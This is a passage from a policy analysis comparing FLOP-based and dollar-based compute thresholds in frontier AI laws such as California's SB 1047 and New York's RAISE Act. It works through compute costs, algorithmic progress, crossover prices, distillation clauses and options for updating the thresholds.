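Since 2024, however, dollar thresholds have gone out of date more slowly than FLOP thresholds, at least at the cloud prices SB 1047 relied on. The cost of 10^26 operations on H100s rose from about $140 million in early 2024 to $192 million in October 2026, so $100 million bought 27% fewer operations. If algorithmic efficiency (a) grew 3-fold a year, capability rose roughly 20-fold at a FLOP threshold over that period and roughly 15-fold at a dollar threshold based on these prices.

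Chip rental prices probably can't keep rising while chips improve. A legislature can therefore reasonably expect the FLOP threshold to have the advantage on capability over five or ten years, but shouldn't count on it over two or three.

### What it costs to reach the line

If 10^26 operations cost $100 million at the start and p grows 1.35-fold a year, the same run costs $41 million after three years and $22 million after five. The cost of reaching the FLOP threshold halves about every 28 months.

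*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) makes a similar calculation for the executive order's threshold. Assuming that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, Scharre projected that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $155 million in 2024 and $30 million in 2029. He concluded that only a fairly small number of developers could reach the threshold during the 2020s.

So far the cost has fallen less than he expected. His rate implies about $60 million by late 2026, but the run still cost about $155 million with 16-bit numbers at the median reserved price for Nvidia's B300.

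A fixed dollar threshold protects a developer whose budget stays small, but not one whose budget grows with the industry's. A start-up that raised its training budget 2.4-fold a year, a low estimate of growth at the frontier, would go from $10 million to $138 million in three years and cross the threshold without gaining on the leaders.

### How far the frontier moves away

Most estimates of frontier spending come from Epoch AI. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites Epoch's finding that the cost of the final training run, counting energy and a share of the hardware, has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

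Estimates for individual models give similar rates. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, puts the most expensive run of 2017 at $600,000 and those of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra at around $100 million. If the $100 million is treated as a 2023 figure, costs grew about 2.3-fold a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses lower figures from Epoch AI, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, which imply growth of about 2.7-fold a year. The two growth rates are fairly close, even though the estimates of GPT-4's cost differ by a factor of more than two.

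*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that budgets rose because developers enlarged their runs faster than computing became cheaper. The yearly growth in operations should therefore equal the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in price-performance, p. With p at 1.35, operations grow 3.2-fold a year if spending grows 2.4-fold, and 4.7-fold if spending grows 3.5-fold. The lower result is close to Scharre's figure for large models, a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. The higher result is within the 4- to 5-fold range that Kumar and Manning (2025) cite in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

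If the largest run is exactly at both thresholds at the start, three years of such growth takes it this far above them:

| Yearly growth in frontier spending | Dollar line | FLOP line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 14 times | 34 times |
| 3.5 | 43 times | 105 times |

A dollar threshold lasts longer than a FLOP threshold, but both fall far behind the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, growing budgets account for roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of the widening gap between a FLOP threshold and the frontier. A dollar threshold removes only the rest, which comes from cheaper computing.

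President Biden's October 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass it, in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations by the end of 2026, ten times the threshold.

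If that round figure is right, the largest runs grew just under threefold per year after GPT-4. At 4.5-fold per year, they would have passed 5 × 10^27 FLOP. High rents may explain some of the shortfall, and better methods may have reduced the need for larger runs. Developers mostly keep their totals secret, so the round figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Spending can't grow this fast forever. Scharre expected growth to slow as the cost of a training run approached tens of billions of dollars, about the limit for a private company. If budgets stopped growing, the leaders would keep moving further above the FLOP threshold but not the dollar threshold.

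### Testing a projection from 2024

Salvador forecast one of the steepest cost declines for models at the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Training such a model in 2024 would have cost over $150 million. Salvador projected that training an equally capable model would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030.

The numbers come from Scharre, who assumed that price-performance doubles every 2.1 years and that the operations needed for a given capability halve every 8.4 months. Together these cut the cost of that capability by a factor of about 3.7 a year. Starting from $155 million in 2024, the cost falls to $11 million in 2026, $0.8 million in 2028 and less than $100,000 during 2029, so Salvador's figures follow from the assumptions. Scharre's claim that 10^24 operations in 2028 will match 10^26 in 2024 is less exact. Halving every 8.4 months gives a 52-fold saving over four years, so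 the equivalent run would take about 1.9 × 10^24 operations.

The forecast for 2028 is quite sensitive to both rates:

| Yearly growth in a | Cost in 2028 if p grows 1.35-fold a year | Cost in 2028 if computing gets no cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | $5.6 million | $19 million |
| 2 | $2.9 million | $9.7 million |
| 3 | $580,000 | $1.9 million |
| 10 | $4,700 | $16,000 |

For the cost to fall to $1 million by 2028, algorithmic efficiency has to grow at least 2.6-fold a year if computing gets cheaper at the assumed rate, and at least 3.5-fold if it doesn't. The central estimate of 3-fold a year meets the first condition but falls slightly short of the second. The projection is therefore plausible, but someone who trusts the controlled experiments on small models should expect a cost of several million dollars.

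Early evidence suggests that the most efficient developers may be keeping pace with Scharre's rates, which imply a cost of about $4 million by late 2026. Magic's larger run cost about that much, while Magic calculated a cost of more than $100 million for DeepSeek's recipe. The comparison is loose because nobody is known to have trained a model with 10^26 operations in 2024 to serve as the standard, and because Magic's figure leaves out later training.

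Salvador then argues that a regulator would have to raise the threshold, because it would otherwise be "regulating any actor with even a few chips at its disposal". This confuses the cost of reaching 10^26 operations with the $100,000 future cost of matching a 2024 model's capability, which by then would take far fewer operations. Scharre estimates that reaching 10^26 would still cost about $30 million in 2029. Three H100s, worth roughly $100,000, would need more than 2,600 years to perform that many operations.

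The warning would be correct if the regulator kept lowering the threshold to hold capability constant. Salvador, like Heim and Koessler, recognises that a regulator has reasons to raise the threshold and reasons to lower it.

### How many models cross a fixed line

A regulator's workload depends on how many models cross the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast the total released by the end of each year. The table gives their median estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

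| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 (0 to 0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

The number of new models also rises each year. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 17 models cross 10^26 FLOP in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. The Center for Data Innovation cites a similar projection from Epoch AI, in which about 30 notable models will have crossed that line by 2027 and more than 200 by the end of the decade. The two forecasts are not independent, however, because Kumar and Manning also used Epoch AI's database.

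Kumar and Manning began with the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when runs within a factor of ten of the largest typically used about 90% of training compute. Finally, they filled each size range with simulated models until its share ran out.

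They tested the method by predicting the counts for 2020 to 2023, and the true numbers fell within their 90% intervals. But this is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Epoch AI's database covers only notable models, which biases the forecast downwards. The forecast could also be biased upwards, because the method assumes that developers will keep putting most of their training compute into very large runs, when they might instead find ways to improve smaller ones.

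A dollar threshold would cover fewer models, but their number would still grow. If $100 million bought 10^26 operations in 2024 and p, the number of operations per dollar, grew 1.35-fold a year, the same sum would buy 3.3 × 10^26 by 2028. Interpolating between Kumar and Manning's medians for 10^26 and 10^27 gives about 46 models above that level, compared with 81 above 10^26. The true number would be somewhat higher, because $100 million bought fewer operations when earlier models were released, so they had a lower bar to pass. A dollar threshold might therefore cut the regulator's list by a little less than half, which is useful, but the list would still be longer than the handful of models legislators had in mind in 2024.

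Only a threshold that moves with the largest training run keeps the number of new models covered each year steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. All these figures count models rather than companies, and one large developer may release several models in a year.

### The case for each line

Scharre gives a good reason to leave a FLOP threshold where it is. He expected frontier training runs to reach 10^28 operations by the late 2020s. Developers limited to 10^26 would then need about five years of improvements in methods to match those models. Until then, any developer able to match them would be above the threshold and subject to the law.

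A dollar threshold would considerably shorten the delay before uncovered developers match the frontier. Suppose the threshold equalled the cost of 10^26 operations in 2024 and the frontier reached 10^28 in 2028. At Scharre's rates, a developer spending just under the threshold could by then buy 3.7 × 10^26 operations. Cheaper computing and better methods would let it match the 2028 frontier about two and a half years later. The FLOP threshold would give governments nearly twice as long to prepare for such models from developers they don't supervise.

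Some people who accepted the $100 million condition in SB 1047 argued that the first dangerous models would probably be expensive, so the law would cover them. By the time cheaper versions followed, they argued, governments would have had time to respond, or AI would have changed the world so much that the old threshold hardly mattered.

They acknowledged two exceptions, though they thought both unlikely. AI might become dangerous soon, while frontier training runs still cost about $100 million, or a sudden advance in methods might make a cheap run dangerous. In either case, they argued, much would depend on getting governments to act quickly, whatever the threshold in the statute.

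The argument is fairly strong as a defence of covering only expensive models. It is weaker as a reason to prefer dollars to FLOP. Suppose the two thresholds start out equal at $100 million and 10^26 operations, and the first dangerous model appears three years later at a cost of $1 billion. It is then ten times over the dollar threshold and about 25 times over the FLOP threshold. The time before an uncovered developer can reproduce it is:

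| Yearly growth in a | Dollar line | FLOP line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 3 | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |

If the first dangerous models are expensive to train, both thresholds give some warning, but the FLOP threshold gives more. The case for a dollar threshold must then rest on the burden that a FLOP threshold puts on small developers. In the central example, the FLOP threshold gives about 15 more months of warning. By the end of that period, a training run of 10^26 operations costs only $17 million, so the law covers developers with budgets of that size, most of whose models may be harmless. Whether the extra warning justifies this depends on what the law requires. Reporting a training run might be an acceptable burden for a company spending $17 million, but a yearly outside audit might not be.

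### The late-2026 dispute over 10^25

These disagreements became public in a dispute over a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had written and the press obtained in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the company's policy proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account and attacks the draft as too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that other safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

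The draft classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked it from the other side. In a post on 17 October, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. On 30 November he added that 10^25 was about 100 times below the compute used to train the leading models. He argued that rich companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals.

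Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the lower number on 4 December. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, he said that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, some of them considerably fewer. These included some models that had advanced the frontier, so a threshold of 10^26 could miss very capable models. He said that relying on it alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

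McCandlish is concerned with how capable a model trained at the threshold is. Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, a later California law, and since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. That tenfold cut, 32 months after the executive order, offsets algorithmic progress of about 2.4-fold a year. If progress were 3-fold a year, keeping capability at the threshold at its October 2023 level would have required a 19-fold cut, to about 5 × 10^24, so Anthropic's proposal is moderate by this measure.

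Sacks is concerned with entry cost and distance from the frontier. At the late-2026 prices used above, 10^25 operations cost about $15 million to $19 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. If p then grew 1.35-fold a year, the cost would fall to between $6 million and $8 million after three years. So his word "eventually" is justified if the law has no other exemption for small companies. Applying the threshold only to large developers, which is how McCandlish described Anthropic's recommendation, would avoid much of the problem.

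McCandlish's disclosure weakens the claim that 10^25 is 100 times below the frontier. If a model can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, then 10^25 is less than ten times below at least some frontier models. A ratio of operations exaggerates the difference in capability when the leading developers use different methods.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, noted that the disclosed totals include training done after the main run, which makes them more striking. But Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the disclosure leaves open whether the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed 3 × 10^26 for an early version of Fable. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 still covered Anthropic's strongest models in 2026 but missed others that were nearly as strong.

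McCandlish and Sacks also disagree about whom the lower threshold would burden most. McCandlish expected it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believed Anthropic trained more efficiently and so had more models between 10^25 and 10^26. Sacks expected smaller companies to suffer more. Both could be right, since Anthropic might have more models to report while a start-up spent a larger share of its money on compliance.

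A $100 million threshold would have covered some Claude models that 10^26 missed, because at late-2026 cloud prices and with 16-bit numbers, that sum bought only about 5 to 6.5 × 10^25 operations. It would still have missed those that used "considerably less" compute, and it would have exempted every start-up that Sacks was worried about. Even a threshold of 10^25 operations might miss some very efficient developers. At the same prices, the $4 million that Magic spent on its larger run buys only about 2 to 3 × 10^24 operations.

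## When a law requires both lines

SB 1047 covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying under either figure. New York's legislature passed a similar two-part test in 2025. Under such a test, only one threshold matters at any given time, and cheaper computing changes which one.

A dollar threshold of D is equivalent to D × p operations, where p is the number of operations a dollar buys. A model that has to pass both thresholds has to pass the higher one:

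line when a law requires both = the larger of F and D × p

If a law instead covers any model that passes either threshold, the lower one decides:

line when either is enough = the smaller of F and D × p

While 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, every model that passes the FLOP threshold also passes the dollar threshold, so the dollar condition exempts nobody. The capability of a model at the threshold then grows only as fast as methods improve. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the FLOP condition becomes redundant, and capability at the threshold grows at the faster dollar rate, p × a.

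An "either" rule changes in the opposite direction. It begins as a dollar threshold and becomes a FLOP threshold when computing gets cheap enough.

If a law takes effect when 10^26 operations cost $155 million, and p then grows 1.35-fold a year, the two thresholds coincide after about 18 months.

| | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Line at the start | 10^26 | 6.5 × 10^25 |
| Line after five years | 2.9 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
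| Entry cost at the start | $155 million | $100 million |
| Entry cost after five years | $100 million | $35 million |

The two-part test never covers anyone who spends less than $100 million, however cheap computing becomes. A rule that requires meeting only one threshold suits a legislature more worried about dangerous models than about small companies, because it covers every run above 10^26 operations.

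When compute rental prices rise, a $100 million threshold alone might cover training runs above 4 × 10^25 operations, but a two-part test still exempts everything up to 10^26. Price swings can therefore make a two-part test looser than its FLOP threshold alone, but never stricter.

### The crossover price

The thresholds in SB 1047 coincide when a dollar buys 10^26 ÷ 10^8, or 10^18, operations. A chip's crossover rent, the hourly price at which this happens, is the number of operations it performs in an hour divided by 10^18. An H100 using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so its crossover rent is about $1.42 an hour. Faster chips and less precise numbers raise the crossover rent, as the table shows for prices in October and November 2026.

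| Chip and number format | Crossover rent | Price in late 2026 | Threshold that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | $1.42 | $2.74 (completed rentals) | FLOP |
| H100, 8-bit | $2.85 | $2.74 (completed rentals) | Dollar, just |
| B300, 16-bit | $3.24 | $5.02 (reserved) | FLOP |
| B300, 8-bit | $6.48 | $5.02 (reserved) | Dollar |

The 8-bit rows assume the full doubling of speed, which real runs may not reach.

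SB 1047 could therefore have treated two developers differently even if they performed the same number of operations on the same day. At the B300's reserved price, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs about $186 million with 16-bit numbers and $93 million with 8-bit numbers, so the bill would have covered only the developer that used 16-bit numbers.

H100 rental prices came closest to the crossover in late 2025. The thresholds would have coincided for a developer at 48% utilisation paying $1.70 an hour, the low that SemiAnalysis recorded for one-year contracts. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* found smaller cloud companies charging as little as $1.49 around the same time, while Amazon and Google charged roughly $3 to $4.

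On the B200, a newer chip, the threshold that was harder to meet changed during the price surge of spring 2026. In early March it was the dollar threshold, because $100 million bought 1.4 × 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers. By late April it was the FLOP threshold again. Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, reports that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days, so a developer signing a long contract might never have been offered the low price. Whether the dollar threshold was ever the harder one to meet that spring depends on whether the "average market price" includes spot prices, contract prices or both.

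### SB 1047 as if the governor had signed it

To estimate the line year by year, one also has to adjust the $100 million for inflation, as the bill required from January 2026. At 3% a year, it would have risen to $103 million in 2026 and about $109 million in 2028. The estimates below use three assumptions about prices:

- **Low.** Developers get the full benefit of 8-bit numbers, at Clark's rent in 2024 and the B300's reserved price in late 2026. Price-performance then grows 49% a year.
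- **Middle.** Developers use 16-bit numbers at the same rents, and price-performance then grows 35% a year.
- **High.** The 2024 cost is Scharre's $155 million, and the 2026 cost uses the B200's on-demand price with 16-bit numbers. Price-performance then grows 30% a year.

Each cell gives the effective line in operations, with the cost of 10^26 operations in brackets. The figures for 2028 assume that the state agency does not change the FLOP threshold.

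| Prices | 2024 | Late 2026 | Late 2028 | Dollar threshold takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.4 × 10^26 ($69 million) | 1.3 × 10^26 ($77 million) | 3.1 × 10^26 ($35 million) | By 2024 |
| Middle | 10^26 ($140 million) | 10^26 ($155 million) | 1.3 × 10^26 ($85 million) | Around January 2028 |
| High | 10^26 ($155 million) | 10^26 ($247 million) | 10^26 ($146 million) | Late 2029 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic for 2024 and 2026, given DeepSeek's experience with 8-bit numbers. If so, Mowshowitz was wrong to expect the dollar threshold to become the binding one before the end of 2024. That threshold, which had dismayed the bill's supporters, would have exempted almost nobody in the bill's first two years.

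The dates after 2026 are much less certain because of the chip surplus The Information reported in late November. In the middle case, prices have to fall only about a third from their late-2026 level before the dollar threshold becomes the binding one. If the whole market matched SpaceX's cut of nearly 30%, 10^26 operations would cost about $109 million, and the crossover could come in 2027.

Even at low prices, the dollar condition only roughly triples the effective line by late 2028. If methods improve threefold a year, capability at any fixed number of operations rises about 80-fold between late 2024 and late 2028. Switching from "or" to "and" would have weakened the bill, but far less than leaving the FLOP threshold fixed.

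SB 1047 would have covered fewer models than the EU's law mainly because its FLOP threshold was ten times higher. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, instead attributes the difference to SB 1047's cost condition. As of May 2026, the Epoch AI data that CSIS uses showed three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The FLOP threshold alone would have excluded those fifteen. At low prices, the cost condition could also have exempted a model between 10^26 and about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, but at middle or high prices it would have exempted none.

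### What the agency could have repaired

California's Government Operations Agency could have updated SB 1047's FLOP threshold but not its dollar threshold. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, compared this power to the Commerce Department's discretion to adjust the threshold in the 2023 executive order. But the executive order had no dollar condition, so the department could have covered smaller models by lowering its FLOP threshold. In California, lowering the FLOP threshold below D × p would have covered no more models, because a model also had to meet the dollar threshold.

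The agency's first revision could have applied from January 2027. On the middle assumption, the indexed dollar threshold would then have corresponded to about 7 × 10^25 operations. The agency could have lowered the effective line to that level, a 1.4-fold cut. If methods improved threefold a year, keeping the capability of models at the line the same as in January 2024 would have required a 27-fold cut, to 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

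Even this small power would have lasted only about a year. After the crossover in early 2028, the agency could have lowered the FLOP threshold to 10^25, or even to zero, without covering any more models. On the high assumption, the power would have lasted almost three years, and in January 2027 the agency could have kept adding models by lowering the threshold to about 4.5 × 10^25.

The agency could always have raised the line by raising the FLOP threshold above D × p. If models of 10^26 operations had proved harmless, it could have exempted them by moving the line to 10^27. It could therefore narrow the law's coverage but do little to widen it. Under a rule that covers models crossing either line, an agency can always lower the effective line by lowering F but cannot raise it above D × p.

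The agency could not have solved the problem by defining the price of computing either. Its other tasks, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), were to write rules for audits and guidance on preventing critical harm.

The agency's power would have lasted longer for fine-tuned models. Their thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, which coincide when a dollar buys 3 × 10^18 operations, around 2031 in the middle case. In late 2026, an agency with the power to act could have lowered the operations threshold to about 6.6 × 10^24 before reaching the dollar limit.

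### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed in June 2025 with the same pair of numbers. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a "compute cost" above $100 million. The developer of such a model would have had to write and publish a safety protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and refrain from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

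The definition of compute cost specified two things that SB 1047 had left open. It counted only the final training run, so a developer did not have to include the cost of failed runs and experiments. It also used the average *published* price of cloud computing in the United States, whereas SB 1047 referred only to market prices.

The word "published" considerably changes the estimated cost. For the week of 12 October 2026, EconoTimes gives a preliminary median of $3.53 an hour across 36 advertised H100 listings. At that price, 10^26 operations cost $248 million with 16-bit numbers, compared with $192 million at the price of completed rentals.

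Some published prices were higher still. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. The run costs $316 million at $4.50 and $419 million at $5.97, the price IntuitionLabs gives for H100s that customers reserve and prepay on Amazon.

Using published prices would have delayed the crossover, because large customers usually pay less than the advertised rate. The median advertised price for an H100 would have had to fall by 60%, to $1.42 an hour, before the dollar threshold affected which models were covered. The act also had no inflation adjustment, which would have delayed the crossover slightly further. At the B200's on-demand price and 30% annual improvement, the crossover would have come around 2030.

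But New York gave no agency the power to change either threshold. Only the legislature could have lowered the FLOP threshold between 2026 and the crossover, the period when doing so would have covered more models.

### A separate line for distilled models

The act also covered some models that cost far less than $100 million, because distillation can cheaply copy most of a strong model's abilities. In Ho's example, distillation takes 3% of the computing used to train the parent model. At that rate, copying a model trained with 10^26 operations takes 3 × 10^24 operations, which cost about $4.6 million at the B300's reserved price and $7.4 million at the B200's on-demand price.

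A legislature could cover such a copy by lowering its general threshold to 3 × 10^24 operations, but the law would then also cover many weaker models that had learned nothing from a frontier model. A separate threshold avoids this by applying only to models with a powerful parent.

The New York State Senate's first printed version of the bill counted every model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, whatever it cost. The version that passed added a minimum compute cost of $5 million. In late 2026 that bought roughly 2 to 3 × 10^24 operations, so a copy like the one in Ho's example would have been close to the minimum.

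This threshold had no FLOP condition, so it would have gone out of date at the dollar rate from the start. If price-performance grew 1.35-fold a year, $5 million would buy 4.5 times as many operations after five years, and better methods would make each operation more useful. A developer could then distil a much better copy without reaching the threshold.

CSIS thinks legislators probably added the clause because of DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which CSIS describes as distilled. But the clause would not have covered R1, because the parent model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The first model known to have passed 10^26 operations was Grok 3, in February 2025.

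A later model like R1 would probably have escaped as well. The act's duties fell only on a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on the final runs of such models. A company that distilled one model for $6 million would have met only the first condition. It would have needed to train about 16 more models at that price to have any duties. The clause therefore applied mainly to leading companies that distilled their own large models, and did little about cheap copies made by outsiders.

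The definition of distillation left further gaps. It covered only "supervised" training, in which a model learns to reproduce examples, so a developer who used a stronger model to grade a weaker one's attempts might have argued that the clause did not apply. The new model also had to be smaller than its parent and have similar capabilities. Because the parent had to meet the two-part test, a model distilled from another distilled model was exempt, as was one distilled from a model that fell below the $100 million threshold because computing had become cheaper.

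CSIS raises a broader objection, that developers may find other ways to make small but powerful models. Such a model might cost as little as Magic's $4 million run, and no clause on distillation would apply to it.

According to CSIS, Michigan's H.B. 4668, a bill still at an early stage, would apply to a developer that has spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all its models in the previous 12 months. The bill does not require a parent model, so it could cover a cheap model however its developer made it. Because both thresholds are in dollars, a fall in the price of computing cannot change which one is the binding limit.

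### What replaced the dollar provisions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature passed the following year. According to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which cites the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article.

The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model by the 10^26-operation threshold alone. It drops the $100 million compute cost, the $5 million threshold and every mention of distillation. The count now includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model, so a developer can no longer stay below the threshold by leaving out later training. However, a company is a frontier developer only if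 it has used that much computing itself, so slightly modifying another company's model does not make someone a frontier developer.

A $500 million annual revenue threshold now protects small companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that only developers above this threshold have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

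Developers with less revenue that train a frontier model must still publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. These duties depend only on the FLOP threshold. In the middle case, a start-up could train a model with 10^26 operations for about $85 million in late 2028. The original act would have exempted the start-up, but the amended act requires it to report. A distilled copy of the same model, trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, is outside the amended definition even if a company with billions in revenue makes it.

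## Updating the line, or testing the company instead

New York's legislators deleted their ageing dollar thresholds. A legislature can also keep a threshold and update it, either through a formula in the statute or by letting an official adjust it. Several recent laws and bills test the size of the company as well as the size of the training run. These fixes address different ways thresholds go out of date, and a fix for one often makes another worse.

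### Indexing the number

SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have risen with California's consumer price index, so a developer would have had to spend about as much in real terms to reach it in 2030 as in 2026. Without the adjustment, inflation of 3% a year would have cut the threshold's real value by about 14% in five years.

Adjusting the line for inflation keeps the entry cost steady in real terms, but it makes capability below the line grow slightly faster, because each increase lets a developer buy more computing without being covered. With price-performance growing 1.35-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, capability at a fixed dollar line grows 4.05-fold a year. Inflation of 3% raises that to 4.17-fold. The inflation clause did very little harm, because a legislature that could tolerate a tenfold rise in capability would see it only about 12 days sooner.

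An index that held capability constant would have to push the number down. If p and a are the yearly growth factors, the threshold has to be multiplied each year by:

dollar line: 1 ÷ (p × a)

FLOP line: 1 ÷ a

At the same rates, the dollar line has to fall by about 75% a year, from $100 million to $25 million after one year and $1.5 million after three. The three-year figure would be $5.1 million if methods improve only 2-fold a year, and about $41,000 if they improve 10-fold a year.

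The right index depends on what the legislature wants to keep constant. The table shows the two thresholds after three years under each index, ignoring inflation and assuming frontier spending grows 2.4-fold a year.

| Held constant | Dollar line, starting at $100 million | FLOP line, starting at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability at the line | $1.5 million | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Entry cost | $100 million | 2.5 × 10^26 |
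| Distance from the frontier | $1.4 billion | 3.4 × 10^27 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 900 in either unit. A legislature can't use one index both to catch dangerous models and to track the leaders.

Indexing a dollar threshold to the price of computing, rather than to consumer prices, would make it a FLOP threshold, because the indexed amount would always buy the same number of operations. Between early 2024 and October 2026, the cost of 10^26 operations on H100s rose from about $140 million to $192 million, so this index would have raised a $100 million threshold to $137 million. A legislature that wants this result could more simply set the threshold in operations.

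The capability index would also be hard to apply, because nobody publishes an agreed figure for algorithmic progress the way government statisticians publish a consumer price index every month. The statute could instead set a fixed schedule, for example by dividing the FLOP line by 3 every year. Developers could plan around that, but the legislature would be relying on one estimate of progress. If methods actually improved 2-fold a year, the strongest uncovered model after three years would have 3.4 times less effective compute than the legislature intended. If they improved 10-fold a year, it would have 37 times more.

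### A line drawn in pretraining loss

The law would not need an estimate of a if it measured the results of training. One candidate is pretraining loss, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026. A law could cover any model whose loss on a standard sample of text fell below a fixed value.

A developer that found a better method would then reach the line with fewer operations, and the law would still cover its model. This would deal with much of the decay in capability without anyone revising a number. It would also capture sudden changes like those METR found in OpenAI's record for 2026, whether they came from better methods or more computing.

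If the threshold were based on a model's loss, the cost of training a model that reaches it would fall as quickly as it would have under the April draft of SB 1047. The legislature would therefore need a separate exemption if it wanted to spare small developers.

The omission of reinforcement learning, which Jared Kaplan of Anthropic stressed in his December reply, is a serious gap in a legal threshold. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the line and spend the rest of its budget on later training, and its model might be far more capable than others with the same loss. A FLOP count that covers later training at least includes that extra work.

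There are also smaller difficulties. A law would need a sample of text that no developer had trained on, and a correction for the different ways companies split text into tokens. Before training starts, a developer knows its planned number of operations but can only forecast its loss.

### Letting officials revise the line

If no formula is reliable, someone has to look at the evidence and change the number. *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) calls updating perhaps the most important part of an AI policy. Arnold and Bernardo work at the Institute for Law and AI, but were giving their own views on a draft of the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. They expect any fixed threshold to fail by default. It may cover too much if large models prove harmless, and at the same time too little if distillation and better methods make some smaller models dangerous.

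They also explain why legislators hesitate to delegate this power. Companies want to know their obligations in advance, an agency might stretch the law beyond what its drafters intended, and state officials may lack the expertise. Their remedies include reviews on fixed dates and a statement of the law's purpose to limit what an update can do. One sample clause would let updates cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that materially increase a named risk.

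That clause contains two purposes, which can require opposite changes to the threshold. An agency would normally raise a FLOP threshold to track the most advanced models, but it might have to lower the threshold to track risk. An agency with both purposes could justify either decision, so the legislature would do better to rank the purposes.

Arnold and Bernardo also suggest ways to narrow a law without moving its threshold. Small companies could have lighter duties, for instance, and the regulator could exempt a model after months of use in which it hasn't contributed to the risk the law targets. Exemptions would help as falling costs let more developers afford 10^26 operations, because the regulator could exempt the harmless models one by one and leave the threshold where it is. But exemptions would do nothing about rising capability below the threshold, because nobody would examine those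 models.

### SB 53's yearly review

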